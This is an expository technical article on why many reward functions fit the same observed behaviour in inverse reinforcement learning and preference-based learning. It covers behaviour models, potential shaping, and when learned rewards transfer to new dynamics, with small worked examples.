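# Choosing a reward function when observed behaviour fits many

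## Learning a reward from behaviour

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function from data on the behaviour or preferences of a person or machine. A reward function scores each action an agent can take in each situation. Reward learning is useful when people can demonstrate or recognise good behaviour but cannot write down a score that would produce it. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives examples from several fields. A labour economist tries to infer workers' utility function from their choices between job offers, and a health economist does the same with physicians' treatment decisions. An engineer tries to infer a reward from the behaviour of expert pilots or drivers, hoping to train a controller on it. In all these cases, the data include situations and actions but not the reward.

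Many reward functions usually fit the same record of behaviour equally well. This is harmless for some purposes but damaging for others, because two rewards that agree on everything in the data can favour different actions in a new setting. Stating the problem precisely requires a model of sequential decisions, an assumption about how choices depend on rewards, and a statement of what the learned reward is for.

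### Decision processes

Researchers model sequential decisions as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in a state s and takes an action a. The transition model p gives the probability p(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′, which depends only on the current state and action. The reward function r assigns the step a reward r(s, a). A policy π specifies the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state.

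The return of a run is the total reward along it, which must be kept finite. One way is to end the run after a fixed number of steps, called the horizon H. *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), later retitled *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, uses a horizon. The other way is to multiply a reward t steps in the future by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses a discount factor.

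Expected return has a simple form under either convention. Let d(s, a) be the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting γᵗ if there is a discount. This table of numbers is the policy's visitation distribution (some authors rescale it to sum to 1, which makes it a distribution in the strict sense). The expected return of π under r is then

J(π; r) = Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a),

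where the sum runs over all pairs of states and actions. If rewards may change from one step to the next, it runs over steps as well. The visits depend on the policy and the transition model but not on the reward, so expected return is linear in the reward. Doubling every reward doubles the return of every policy, and the return of a policy under the average of two rewards is the average of its two returns.

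An optimal policy for r is one with the highest expected return in the given environment, and planning means computing such a policy. A policy's regret is how far its expected return falls below that of an optimal policy under the same reward. The optimal Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on, so an agent that always picks an action with the highest Q-value acts optimally.

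Some authors let the reward also depend on the next state, as r(s, a, s′). Within one environment this adds nothing, since averaging over the possible next states gives a reward on (s, a) alone with the same expected returns. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the two rewards can have different expected returns under a transition model other than the one used in the averaging.

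### Learning from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning is learning a reward function from demonstrations, which are records of an agent acting. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Stuart Russell's 1998 definition of the task as determining the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment. The reward function that produced the behaviour is the target reward. Somebody who only wants to copy the behaviour could learn the policy directly, but a copied policy may be useless when the environment changes, whereas a learner that has the reward can use it to plan again.

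Inferring a reward from behaviour requires a model of behaviour, which is an assumption about how the observed policy depends on the target reward. Four such models recur in the literature.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the observed policy is optimal under the target reward. This assumption is the easiest to state, but it demands the most of the demonstrator. Taken literally, it implies that if a driver sometimes takes one road from a junction and sometimes another, the driver values the two exactly equally. But people make mistakes and have limited information.

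A looser version assumes only that the policy is nearly optimal, with a regret of at most some threshold ε. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) credits this model to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) and extends it to a regret within a known range. The threshold limits how much the demonstrator loses, wherever the mistakes occur. Its strictness depends on the scale of the reward. If all the rewards are tiny, every policy is nearly optimal.

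The two remaining models make mistakes random and costly mistakes rare. In the soft-optimal model, also known as maximum causal entropy, the agent maximises its expected return plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of its action choice at each step. Entropy is a measure of randomness, so a larger λ means more varied behaviour. The resulting policy picks each action with probability

π(a | s) ∝ exp(Qsoft(s, a) / λ),

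where ∝ means "proportional to". Qsoft is a modified Q-value. It adds the immediate reward to the (discounted) expected soft value of the next state, and the soft value of a state is λ · log Σ exp(Qsoft(s, a) / λ), summed over the actions available there. Ordinary planning would take the maximum over actions at that point. The soft value is a smoothed maximum, and it exceeds the true maximum by at most λ times the logarithm of the number of actions.

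Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, derived this policy as the least committed one that matches the average features of the demonstrations. They tested it on a simulated helicopter, using five 100-step flights by a good hovering controller with added noise. An earlier method did badly because it looked for a cost function under which the flights were optimal, and no such function existed. The controller they trained with the soft-optimal model flew at least as well as the demonstrations and often better. Skalse and Abate justify the entropy bonus with the example of a traveller who might miss a connection, and so has reason to prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with changes. The bonus roughly captures this preference for plans that still work after a mistake.

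Econometricians derived the same choice rule from dynamic discrete choice models, in which the agent maximises a payoff that includes a random term for each option, visible only to the agent. Kang proves that, with suitable scaling of the noise, the two models generate the same distribution of behaviour, so no amount of observation can distinguish an agent that likes variety from one with hidden random payoffs.

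The last model is the Boltzmann model, which Ramachandran and Amir adopted in 2007:

π(a | s) ∝ exp(Q(s, a) / β).

Here β is a temperature. When it is near zero, the agent almost always takes the best action, and when it is high, the agent chooses nearly at random. The formula resembles the soft-optimal one but uses the ordinary optimal Q-value, which assumes the agent acts perfectly after the current step. For example, suppose one door leads to a room with two buttons that each give a reward of 1, and another door leads to a room with a single button that gives a reward of 1. Both doors have an optimal Q-value of 1, so a Boltzmann agent picks each half the time. A soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 and no discount assigns the first room a soft value of 1 + log 2 and the second a value of 1, so it picks the first door two times in three. A researcher who watched this agent and assumed the Boltzmann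 model would wrongly conclude that something behind the first door gives a higher reward.

### Learning from comparisons

Preference-based learning uses judgements in place of demonstrations. A person sees two trajectories (records of states and actions) and picks the better one. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model. If G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories under the target reward, the person prefers the first with probability

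exp(G₁) / (exp(G₁) + exp(G₂)).

The probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the returns. Equal returns give even odds, a gap of 1 gives a 73% chance of choosing the better trajectory, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Because the judge sometimes errs, the frequencies of enough repeated answers reveal the size of the gap, whereas a judge who never erred would reveal only which trajectory is better.

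Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat both comparisons and demonstrations as approximately rational choices from a set of options. The set is explicit in a comparison, where it has two members, and implicit in a demonstration, where it contains every trajectory the person could have shown. Jeon et al. note that a learner that is wrong about which options the person had may draw the wrong conclusion about the reward. Their formula for the choice probabilities multiplies each option's return by a coefficient for how rational the person is. As this coefficient grows without limit, the probabilities become a hard constraint that the chosen option's return is at least as high as that of every alternative.

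Lazzati and Metelli add another kind of comparison, between policies. For example, an observer might watch two people drive on many occasions and say who drives better. The learner then infers the observer's reward, regardless of the drivers' own aims.

### The feasible set and the application

Lazzati and Metelli define a piece of feedback as data paired with an assumption that links the data to the target reward. A trajectory carries no information about a reward without such an assumption, for example that the agent was nearly optimal. With unlimited data, each piece of feedback is a constraint that some reward functions satisfy and others violate.

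The feasible set is the set of rewards that satisfy all the constraints. If feedback f₁ allows the set R₁ of rewards, f₂ allows R₂ and so on, the feasible set is R₁ ∩ R₂ ∩ … For a single optimal demonstrator with policy π, it contains every reward r for which J(π; r) equals the highest return that any policy can reach under r. For a nearly optimal demonstrator, it contains every r under which π falls short of that maximum by at most ε, so raising ε can only enlarge the set. A hard preference for one trajectory over another allows only rewards that give the preferred trajectory at least as high a return. New feedback can only remove rewards from the set.

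Even unlimited data does not generally narrow the feasible set to one reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if two rewards would produce exactly the same demonstrations, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them, and the same is true of comparisons. This problem, called partial identifiability, differs from ordinary statistical error, which shrinks as the sample grows, and from misspecification, which is an error in the model of behaviour itself. The feasible set is guaranteed to contain the target reward only if the model of behaviour is right.

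How much partial identifiability matters depends on the application, or what the learned reward is used for. One application is planning in the environment where the demonstrations took place, for instance to imitate the demonstrator. Another is reward transfer, which is planning in an environment with different dynamics. A psychologist or an economist may use the reward only to estimate how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. Skalse and colleagues describe an application as a function from a reward to an output, such as a policy or a ranking. Lazzati and Metelli attach a loss to each possible output, so that an error can be large or small.

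### A two-button example

A very small environment shows the problem. An agent stands in front of two buttons. The left button leads to a room with a prize, and the right button leads to an empty room. Each room offers only one action, after which the run ends, so the horizon is two steps. There is no discount. The agent presses left.

The agent's reward could be r₁, which gives 1 for pressing the left button and 0 for everything else, or r₂, which gives 1 for being in the prize room and nothing for the button press itself. If somebody swaps the wiring so that the left button leads to the empty room and the right button to the prize room, pressing left returns 1 under r₁ but 0 under r₂, and pressing right returns 0 under r₁ but 1 under r₂.

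| Reward | Original wiring, press left | Original wiring, press right | Swapped wiring, press left | Swapped wiring, press right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ (pays for pressing left) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| r₂ (pays for the prize room) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With the original wiring, both rewards make pressing left optimal, so both belong to the feasible set, along with others. A noisier model of behaviour would not distinguish the two, because an agent that presses left with probability q visits the left button and the prize room equally often, and so earns q on average under either reward. The Boltzmann and soft-optimal models are equivalent here because the agent has no choices to make in the rooms. At a temperature of 1, both predict that the agent presses left 73% of the time under either reward. Asking the agent to compare the two possible runs does not help either, since their returns are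 1 and 0 under both rewards.

A learner imitating behaviour under the original wiring can use either r₁ or r₂, because both lead it to press left. After the swap, a policy that presses left with probability q has expected return q under r₁ and 1 − q under r₂. A learner that plans with r₁ presses left, so if the target reward is r₂, its regret is 1, which is all of the available return. Planning with r₂ when the target is r₁ gives the same regret.

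## What behaviour leaves undetermined

The two button rewards belong to a large family of rewards that explain the same behaviour. For each standard model of behaviour, researchers have worked out exactly which rewards the family contains. A second small environment illustrates their results. It has two rooms, one cold and one warm, and at each step an agent either stays where it is or changes rooms. The run never ends, and the discount factor γ is 0.5. An observer knows the agent's policy perfectly and wants to find its reward.

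### An optimal demonstrator

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell described the feasible set for a demonstrator who acts optimally in every state and whose reward R(s) depends only on the state. Let P_π be the matrix of transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy π, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. Let P_a be the same matrix for an agent that always takes action a. The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under π. It equals the reward in s plus γ times the expected value of the next state, so V = R + γP_πV. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

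Every action in a state earns the same R(s), so actions differ only in where they lead. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows step by step, the policy is therefore optimal exactly when the demonstrator's action leads to an expected next value at least as high as any other action does:

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

Suppose the agent in the two rooms always goes to the warm room and stays there. The value of the warm room is then 2R(warm), since 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and the value of the cold room is R(cold) + R(warm). All the inequalities reduce to R(warm) ≥ R(cold). Rewards of 1 for the warm room and 0 for the cold one fit this behaviour, and so do rewards of 3 and −100.

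Rewards of 5 and 5 fit too. A constant reward satisfies the inequalities in any environment because it gives every state the same value. All actions are then equally good, so every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Ng and Russell called this multiplicity of solutions degeneracy and considered it a key difficulty of the approach.

For rewards that also depend on the action, the feasible set contains every reward of the form

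r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − g(s, a),

where V is any function of the state, E averages over the next state s′, and g(s, a) is zero for the demonstrator's action and zero or positive for all others. V is then the optimal value function, and g(s, a) is what an agent loses by taking action a once and acting optimally afterwards. Skalse and colleagues prove a stricter version for a demonstrator who is sure to use every optimal action some of the time. In that case g must be strictly positive for any action the demonstrator never takes. This excludes the constant reward, although rewards extremely close to it remain.

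With n states and k actions, a reward function consists of nk numbers. V contributes n numbers that can take any value, and g contributes n(k − 1) that can take any nonnegative value. So if an optimal demonstrator takes a single action in each state, their behaviour constrains the reward only through inequalities.

A nearly optimal demonstrator, with a regret of at most ε, reveals even less about the reward function. The formula is the same, but the condition on g is weaker. Each state must have at least one action with g = 0, and the demonstrator's regret, which is the sum of d(s, a) · g(s, a) over the state-action pairs it visits, must not exceed ε.

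### Potential shaping

The terms with V in this formula are an example of potential shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, studied it as a way for designers to add rewards that guide a learning agent without changing which policy is best. The designer picks any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and replaces the reward with

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

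Shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. When the discounted rewards are summed along a run, the γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the −Φ(s) from the next, leaving only −Φ(s₀) for the starting state s₀. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. This holds for any transition probabilities, as long as the discount factor is the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping and multiplication by a positive number can make the agent's new policy suboptimal under the old reward.

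Suppose, for example, that r is 1 for every step the agent starts in the warm room and 0 for every step it starts in the cold one, and that the potential is 2 in the warm room and 0 in the cold room. The table shows both rewards and their optimal Q-values.

| Room and action | r | Q-value under r | r′ | Q-value under r′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, stay | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cold, change rooms | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
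| Warm, stay | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Warm, change rooms | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The two rewards describe different motives. Under r the agent is rewarded for being warm, whereas under r′ it gains 1 for entering the warm room, loses 1 for leaving it and receives 0 otherwise. But both rewards give the same optimal policy, and under both, a wrong move in either room reduces the return by 0.5. Shaping lowers both Q-values in the warm room by 2, so the difference between them stays the same.

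The button rewards from the previous section are also related by shaping. With the original wiring, a potential of −1 in the prize room and 0 elsewhere turns r₁ into r₂. Different buttons are optimal under the two rewards after the swap because the shaped reward for pressing a button depends on the room it leads to, while r₂ gives zero for any press, wherever it leads. Writing a shaped reward as a function of state and action alone builds the old transition probabilities into it, so the guarantee covers only the old environment.

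If runs never end, adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of shaping, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. In a task that ends, the potential must be 0 in the final state, so adding a constant is no longer shaping and can change which policy is best.

### Demonstrators who make mistakes

A demonstrator who makes random mistakes gives the observer more information than a perfect one. A soft-optimal demonstrator picks action a with probability exp((Qsoft(s, a) − V(s)) / λ), where V is now the soft value. Taking logarithms and substituting r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] for Qsoft gives

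r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The observer knows π and λ but not V, and any function V is consistent with π. With V as the value of the next states, the soft value of state s under the resulting reward is λ log Σ exp((λ log π(a | s) + V(s)) / λ), which simplifies to V(s) + λ log Σ π(a | s). The probabilities sum to 1, so the second term is zero and the soft value is V(s), as required. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that no other soft value is possible for that reward, so the formula gives the whole feasible set, with one reward for each V. Kang credits this result to the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar, who proved in 2002 that dynamic discrete choice models have the same ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend such results to continuous states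 and actions.

Cao and colleagues explain the size of the set by counting. The reward has nk numbers, and the policy supplies k − 1 independent probabilities in each of the n states, so n numbers remain free, one for each state. The optimal model also left the size of each g(s, a) undetermined, but here the frequency of a mistake shows how bad the mistake is.

In the two rooms, a soft-optimal agent with λ = 1 chooses the warm room 62% of the time, whether its reward is r or r′. An observer recovers r by setting V to 1.95 in the cold room and 2.95 in the warm room, and r′ by setting V to 1.95 and 0.95. Setting V to zero in both rooms gives the log-policy reward, which is −0.47 for choosing the warm room and −0.97 for choosing the cold one, and explains the behaviour just as well.

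Skalse and colleagues show that the Boltzmann model leaves the same freedom in choosing the reward function. Only the first term of the formula changes. It becomes β times the logarithm of the ratio of π(a | s) to the probability of the most likely action in s.

Scaling the reward by a positive constant never changes an optimal agent's behaviour, but it does change a noisy agent's. If the rewards in the two rooms double while λ stays at 1, the agent chooses the warm room 73% of the time. An observer who knows λ can therefore learn the scale of the reward, but one who doesn't cannot distinguish strong preferences from low noise, since doubling both the reward and λ does not change the policy.

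### States the demonstrator never visits

Recordings of behaviour don't directly show the policy in states that never appear in them. Soft-optimal and Boltzmann demonstrators take every action with some probability, so with unlimited data the only additional ambiguity is that rewards can take any value on transitions that no run from the starting states can include.

An optimal demonstrator may avoid large parts of the environment that it could easily reach. Skalse and colleagues point out that the rewards there can vary greatly, but not so much that going there becomes better than what the demonstrator did. If a room behind an unopened door held a large prize, the reward for opening the door would have to be low enough to offset the prize.

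A reward that depends on the next state is ambiguous in one more way. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each state has the same average as a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other, so the demonstrator behaves identically under both rewards. A judge who compares the two outcomes directly would treat them as equal under the first reward, but would usually prefer the outcome worth 2 under the second.

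### Comparisons between trajectories

Comparisons thus leave different parts of the reward undetermined than demonstrations do, and which parts depends on what the judge compares. The table is based on the theorems of Skalse and colleagues for unlimited feedback in one environment. Rewards can depend on the next state, and the observer is assumed to know the discount factor and, where there is noise, the temperature. A lottery is a probability distribution over trajectories.

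| Feedback | Is shaping open? | Is positive scaling open? | What else is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Yes | Yes | The cost of each suboptimal action, and the split of a reward across next states |
| Soft-optimal or Boltzmann policy | Yes | No | The split of a reward across next states |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Only with equal potential in all starting states | No | Rewards for unreachable transitions |
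| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | No | No | Rewards for impossible transitions |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments of any length | No | Yes | Rewards for impossible transitions and, in some environments, other changes that preserve the order and sign of single-step rewards |
| Error-free preferences between lotteries over complete trajectories | Only with equal potential in all starting states | Yes | Rewards for unreachable transitions |

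Noisy comparisons of fragments come closest to revealing the reward itself, but this depends on the generous assumption that the judge compares fragments of different lengths, including a single step with an empty fragment. That last comparison reveals whether the step's reward is positive or negative.

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) studied the more usual format, in which both segments are the same length and the judge prefers the one with the higher total reward. They found three situations in which such preferences do not even determine the optimal policy.

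Comparisons from a judge who never errs may not determine which action is better. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one wins or loses with equal probability and a loss earns −10. If a win earns 11, the risky action is worth 0.5 on average, so it is better than the safe one. If a win earns 9, it is worth −0.5, so it is worse. In both cases, the judge ranks a win above the safe outcome and the safe outcome above a loss. In theory, noise solves this problem because the judge's error rate depends on the difference in reward. In practice, it may not help much. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the judge would mistakenly prefer the safe outcome to a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if a win earns 11 and about once in 8,000 if it earns 9, and few datasets could show that difference.

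Knox and colleagues show that this failure also occurs in deterministic tasks when the segments are too short. For instance, suppose an agent can leave a maze directly for a reward of −10 or take a detour of two steps. The detour is better if each of its steps has a reward of −4, and the direct exit is better if each has a reward of −6. A judge who compares single steps by reward and makes no errors ranks the direct exit last in both cases.

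Another failure occurs in tasks of variable length, even when choices are noisy. Adding a constant c to the reward for every step adds the same amount to both segments, so the probability of each choice stays the same, but the best policy may change. Knox and colleagues give the example of a grid in which an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, so the agent does best by avoiding the goal forever. They encountered this problem in their own experiments, where the summed-reward model performed catastrophically in tasks of this kind until they added a workaround. Constants also cancel in comparisons between answers to a single prompt, so these comparisons leave language-model rewards undetermined up to a constant that can differ for each prompt.

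The third failure occurs when segments are one step long. The discount factor does not affect their reward sums, so comparing them gives no information about how much the agent values future rewards, yet the best policy often depends on this.

Knox and colleagues propose a different model of the judge, in which people prefer the segment with the lower regret, meaning the lower total of g(s, a) over its steps. They illustrate it with two cars. One is about to hit a wall, and the other escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher sum of rewards so far, but most people would probably prefer the second. Under this model every optimal segment has zero regret and every other segment has more, so enough comparisons reveal all the optimal actions and therefore the set of optimal policies, though not the reward itself. This holds with or without noise, and even if the discount factor is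 unknown.

On a grid-based delivery task, the regret model predicted human judges' preferences better than the summed-reward model did and led to better policies. The evidence comes from a single simple task, and the regret model assumes that judges can recognise optimal behaviour, which is less plausible where they lack expertise.

### Behaviour without a model of planning

Every feasible set described so far depends on a model of behaviour that the observer assumes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the observer must infer this model too. They describe a person as a reward paired with a planner, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the data if its planner turns its reward into the observed policy.

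Behaviour alone does not restrict the reward function, because any reward fits any policy if the planner ignores the reward and always outputs that policy. For example, an agent that heads for a warm room may like warmth and plan well, or it may hate warmth and plan so badly that it always gets what it wants least. Watching it in more environments may not help, because the second explanation can also account for the new behaviour.

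A natural reply is that the second explanation is contrived, and that the observer should prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, which measures an object by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They consider three pairs that fit any policy but are useless as accounts of what somebody wants:

- a planner that always outputs the observed policy, with a reward of zero everywhere
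- a greedy planner that maximises the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else
- a planner that minimises the immediate reward, with the negative of that same reward

Each of the three useless pairs takes at most slightly more code than the simplest pair that fits the behaviour. Running the simplest pair's planner on its reward yields the observed policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into any of the three. An observer who accepts the greedy planner must conclude that every action was exactly what the person wanted, and so that the person has never made a mistake.

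The true explanation of a person's behaviour pairs a reward function with a planner that turns it into actions. Reversing the sign of the reward, and adding an instruction to the planner to reverse it back, gives a new pair that produces the same behaviour. The new pair is only a few symbols longer, but it attributes to the person the opposite of their real preferences.

These proofs assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. Somebody could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest description, but only by knowing that pair in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with qualitative support, that the true pair is more complex than the useless ones, because it has to specify people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number influences what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for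 wine. The case against relying on simplicity holds without this conjecture, since a learner that cannot tell a reward from its negative has no safe way to act on either.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions, assumptions about the reward or the planner that observation cannot supply. People routinely judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share such assumptions. The optimal, soft-optimal and Boltzmann models are also normative assumptions. Each excludes the planner that pursues the opposite of its reward before the observer has seen any data.

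## When any reward in the set will do

Sometimes it makes no difference which reward in the feasible set a learner uses. Lazzati and Metelli give the example of a driver who is going very fast. The driver may enjoy speed or may be late. Both explanations predict fast driving on other days when the driver is late, so either will do for predicting only those days. On a day when the driver has plenty of time, only the enjoyment of speed predicts fast driving.

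If all the rewards in a feasible set give the same answer in an application, a learner can use any of them without finding out which one is the target. Skalse and Abate point out that how much the learner needs to know depends on the application. A reward used for imitation need not match the demonstrator's real intentions as long as it helps to reproduce the behaviour, whereas a reward used to study somebody's preferences should match them as closely as possible.

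### Grouping rewards by what they produce

Skalse and colleagues turn this condition into a test by treating the data and the application as functions of the reward. The function f takes a reward and returns the data it would produce with unlimited sampling, such as a policy or the probability of each choice between two trajectories. The function g takes a reward and returns whatever the learner wants to compute.

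Each function sorts all possible rewards into groups, with two rewards in the same group if the function returns the same output for both. The feasible set is the group of f that contains the target reward. A group of g contains rewards that are interchangeable in the application. The data suffice if, for all rewards r₁ and r₂,

f(r₁) = f(r₂) implies g(r₁) = g(r₂).

In other words, every group of f must lie inside a single group of g. The data must distinguish any two rewards that the application treats differently, though it may also distinguish rewards that the application treats alike.

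The agent always goes to the warm room and stays there. Rewards of 1 for the warm room and 0 for the cold one explain this behaviour, and so do rewards of 3 and −100. These two reward functions are in the same group if g returns an optimal policy. They are in different groups if g returns the amount an agent in the cold room would lose by staying there forever, because that loss is 1 under the first and 103 under the second.

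Ambiguity about the reward also carries over from one object to anything computed from it. For example, a Boltzmann policy is computed from the optimal Q-values, so two rewards with the same optimal Q-values have the same Boltzmann policy. If an application requires information that the Q-values don't contain, the policy won't contain it either.

### Which data suffice for which application

The table gives the test's results for three applications. The entries follow from theorems by Skalse and colleagues, and assume unlimited data, a known discount factor and temperature, and rewards that may depend on the next state. "No" means that the data are not enough in general, though they may be in special cases.

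| Data | Optimal policy, same environment | Difference in return between two policies, same environment | Optimal policy, new dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Yes | No | No |
| Soft-optimal or Boltzmann policy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories or of fragments | Yes | Yes | If no new transitions occur |
| Error-free preferences between lotteries over complete trajectories | Yes | Only up to scale | If no new transitions occur |
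| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Only in some environments | No | Only in some environments |

When the data are noisy comparisons of complete trajectories, any reward that fits them will do for planning in the same environment. The odds of each choice determine the difference between the two returns, so a learner who knows the odds for every pair knows every trajectory's return up to a shared constant. A policy's expected return is an average of trajectory returns, so the learner knows that up to the same constant and can rank policies correctly.

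Error-free comparisons fail the test for the same application when outcomes are random. In the earlier example of a safe action and a risky one, the judge gives the same answers whether a win earns 11 or 9, so the two rewards are in the same group of f. But the best action differs between them, so they are in different groups of g.

An optimal policy gives less information about the reward than almost any other kind of data, as the first row of the table shows. For the same reason, computing an optimal policy is one of the applications that need the least information about the reward, and nearly all the data in the table are enough for it if the environment stays the same. This explains why imitation usually works even though the learner doesn't know which reward is the target.

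That result assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action some of the time. Without this assumption, the feasible set contains the constant reward, and a learner planning with that reward could end up doing anything. Skalse and colleagues consider the assumption fairly safe even if it is false. The learner may then wrongly treat an action the demonstrator never took as suboptimal, but it will not treat a suboptimal action as optimal.

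The choice of reward can also matter because practical algorithms often fail to find an optimal policy. Two rewards with the same best policy may rank the remaining policies differently, so a policy that is good but not optimal under one may be bad under the other. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies, which the behaviour of a soft-optimal demonstrator reveals, unlike that of an optimal one.

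### Why new dynamics break potential shaping

In most rows of the table, the answer is less favourable for new dynamics than for the original environment. This matters because engineers often train a system in a simulator whose dynamics differ slightly from those of the real world.

The trouble comes from potential shaping. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities in the original environment, with a row for each pair of state and action and a column for each next state. If Φ is a potential, PΦ lists the expected potential of the next state for each pair. A shaped reward that depends only on the state and action is then

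r′ = r + γPΦ − Φ,

where the last Φ stands for the potential of the current state. Now suppose that the transition probabilities change to P′. Adding and subtracting γP′Φ gives

r′ = r + (γP′Φ − Φ) + γ(P − P′)Φ.

The term in brackets is a shaping term for the new environment, so it does not affect the ranking of policies there. Planning with r′ under the new dynamics is therefore equivalent to planning with r plus the residue γ(P − P′)Φ. This residue is positive for actions that now lead to states of lower potential than before, and negative for actions that lead to states of higher potential. It is zero only where the expected potential of the next state has not changed.

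In the two-button example, the potential that turns r₁ into r₂ is −1 in the prize room and 0 elsewhere, and γ = 1. Pressing left used to lead to the prize room and now leads to the empty one, so its residue is −1 − 0 = −1. Pressing right has a residue of 0 − (−1) = 1. Adding these residues to r₁ lowers the return from pressing left from 1 to 0 and raises the return from pressing right from 0 to 1. These are the returns under r₂ after the swap, and they rank the buttons in the opposite order from r₁.

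A much smaller change to the wiring can also reverse the ranking. Suppose each button works as before nine times in ten and otherwise leads to the wrong room. Both r₁ and r₂ still make pressing left optimal, but the feasible set also contains a reward function that gives −5 for pressing left, 6 for being in the prize room and 0 for everything else. Under this function, with the original wiring, pressing left returns 1 and pressing right returns 0. With the faulty wiring, pressing left returns −5 + 0.9 × 6 = 0.4 and pressing right returns 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, so pressing right is optimal. If the faults were rarer, reversing the ranking would take larger rewards, but the feasible set contains those too unless the size of rewards is limited.

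Rewards that depend on the next state cause a further problem for learning from demonstrations. Suppose an action used to lead to either of two states with equal probability and now leads to the first 60% of the time. Rewards of 50 for reaching the first state and −50 for the second average 0 under the old probabilities, so a demonstrator would behave as if both rewards were 0. Under the new probabilities they average 10. Other pairs of rewards that average 0 under the old probabilities can produce any average under the new ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that this is possible for every action whose transition probabilities have changed, however slightly, so demonstrations place essentially no constraint on the expected reward of those actions in the new environment. The proof does not apply if the reward depends only on the state and action, but the residue from shaping remains.

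Noisy comparisons of trajectories avoid both problems because the judge sees which state each action led to. The shaping they leave undetermined is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for the actual next state s′, which remains a shaping term under any dynamics. They fail only if the new environment contains transitions that could not occur in the old one. The swapped buttons are such a case. Before the swap, nobody could press left and arrive in the empty room, so no comparison could have included that transition.

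### Predictions about policy changes in economics

Economists face the same question when they estimate people's payoffs from their choices and then predict how those people would respond to a change, such as a new subsidy. They call this prediction a counterfactual. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) calls a counterfactual identified if every model that fits the data predicts the same response. This is the shared-meaning condition, with predicted behaviour as the application. The agents in the paper have hidden random payoffs and behave the same way as soft-optimal agents.

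Their method starts with any one action J as a reference. For a soft-optimal agent, the rewards for J and its choice probabilities determine the value function V, and V determines the rewards for every other action. If r_a lists the rewards for action a in every state, then

r_a = A_a r_J + b_a, where A_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹.

The choice probabilities determine b_a, and the transition probabilities determine A_a. The only unknowns are the rewards for J, one for each state. A counterfactual is identified exactly when the predicted behaviour does not depend on these unknowns.

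If only the dynamics change, this requires A_a to be the same before and after the change for every action. Every shaping term for the old dynamics is then also a shaping term for the new dynamics, so the residue is harmless. The condition holds, for example, when actions don't affect the next state in either environment, because A_a is then the identity matrix. In models where actions do affect the next state, the condition is very restrictive.

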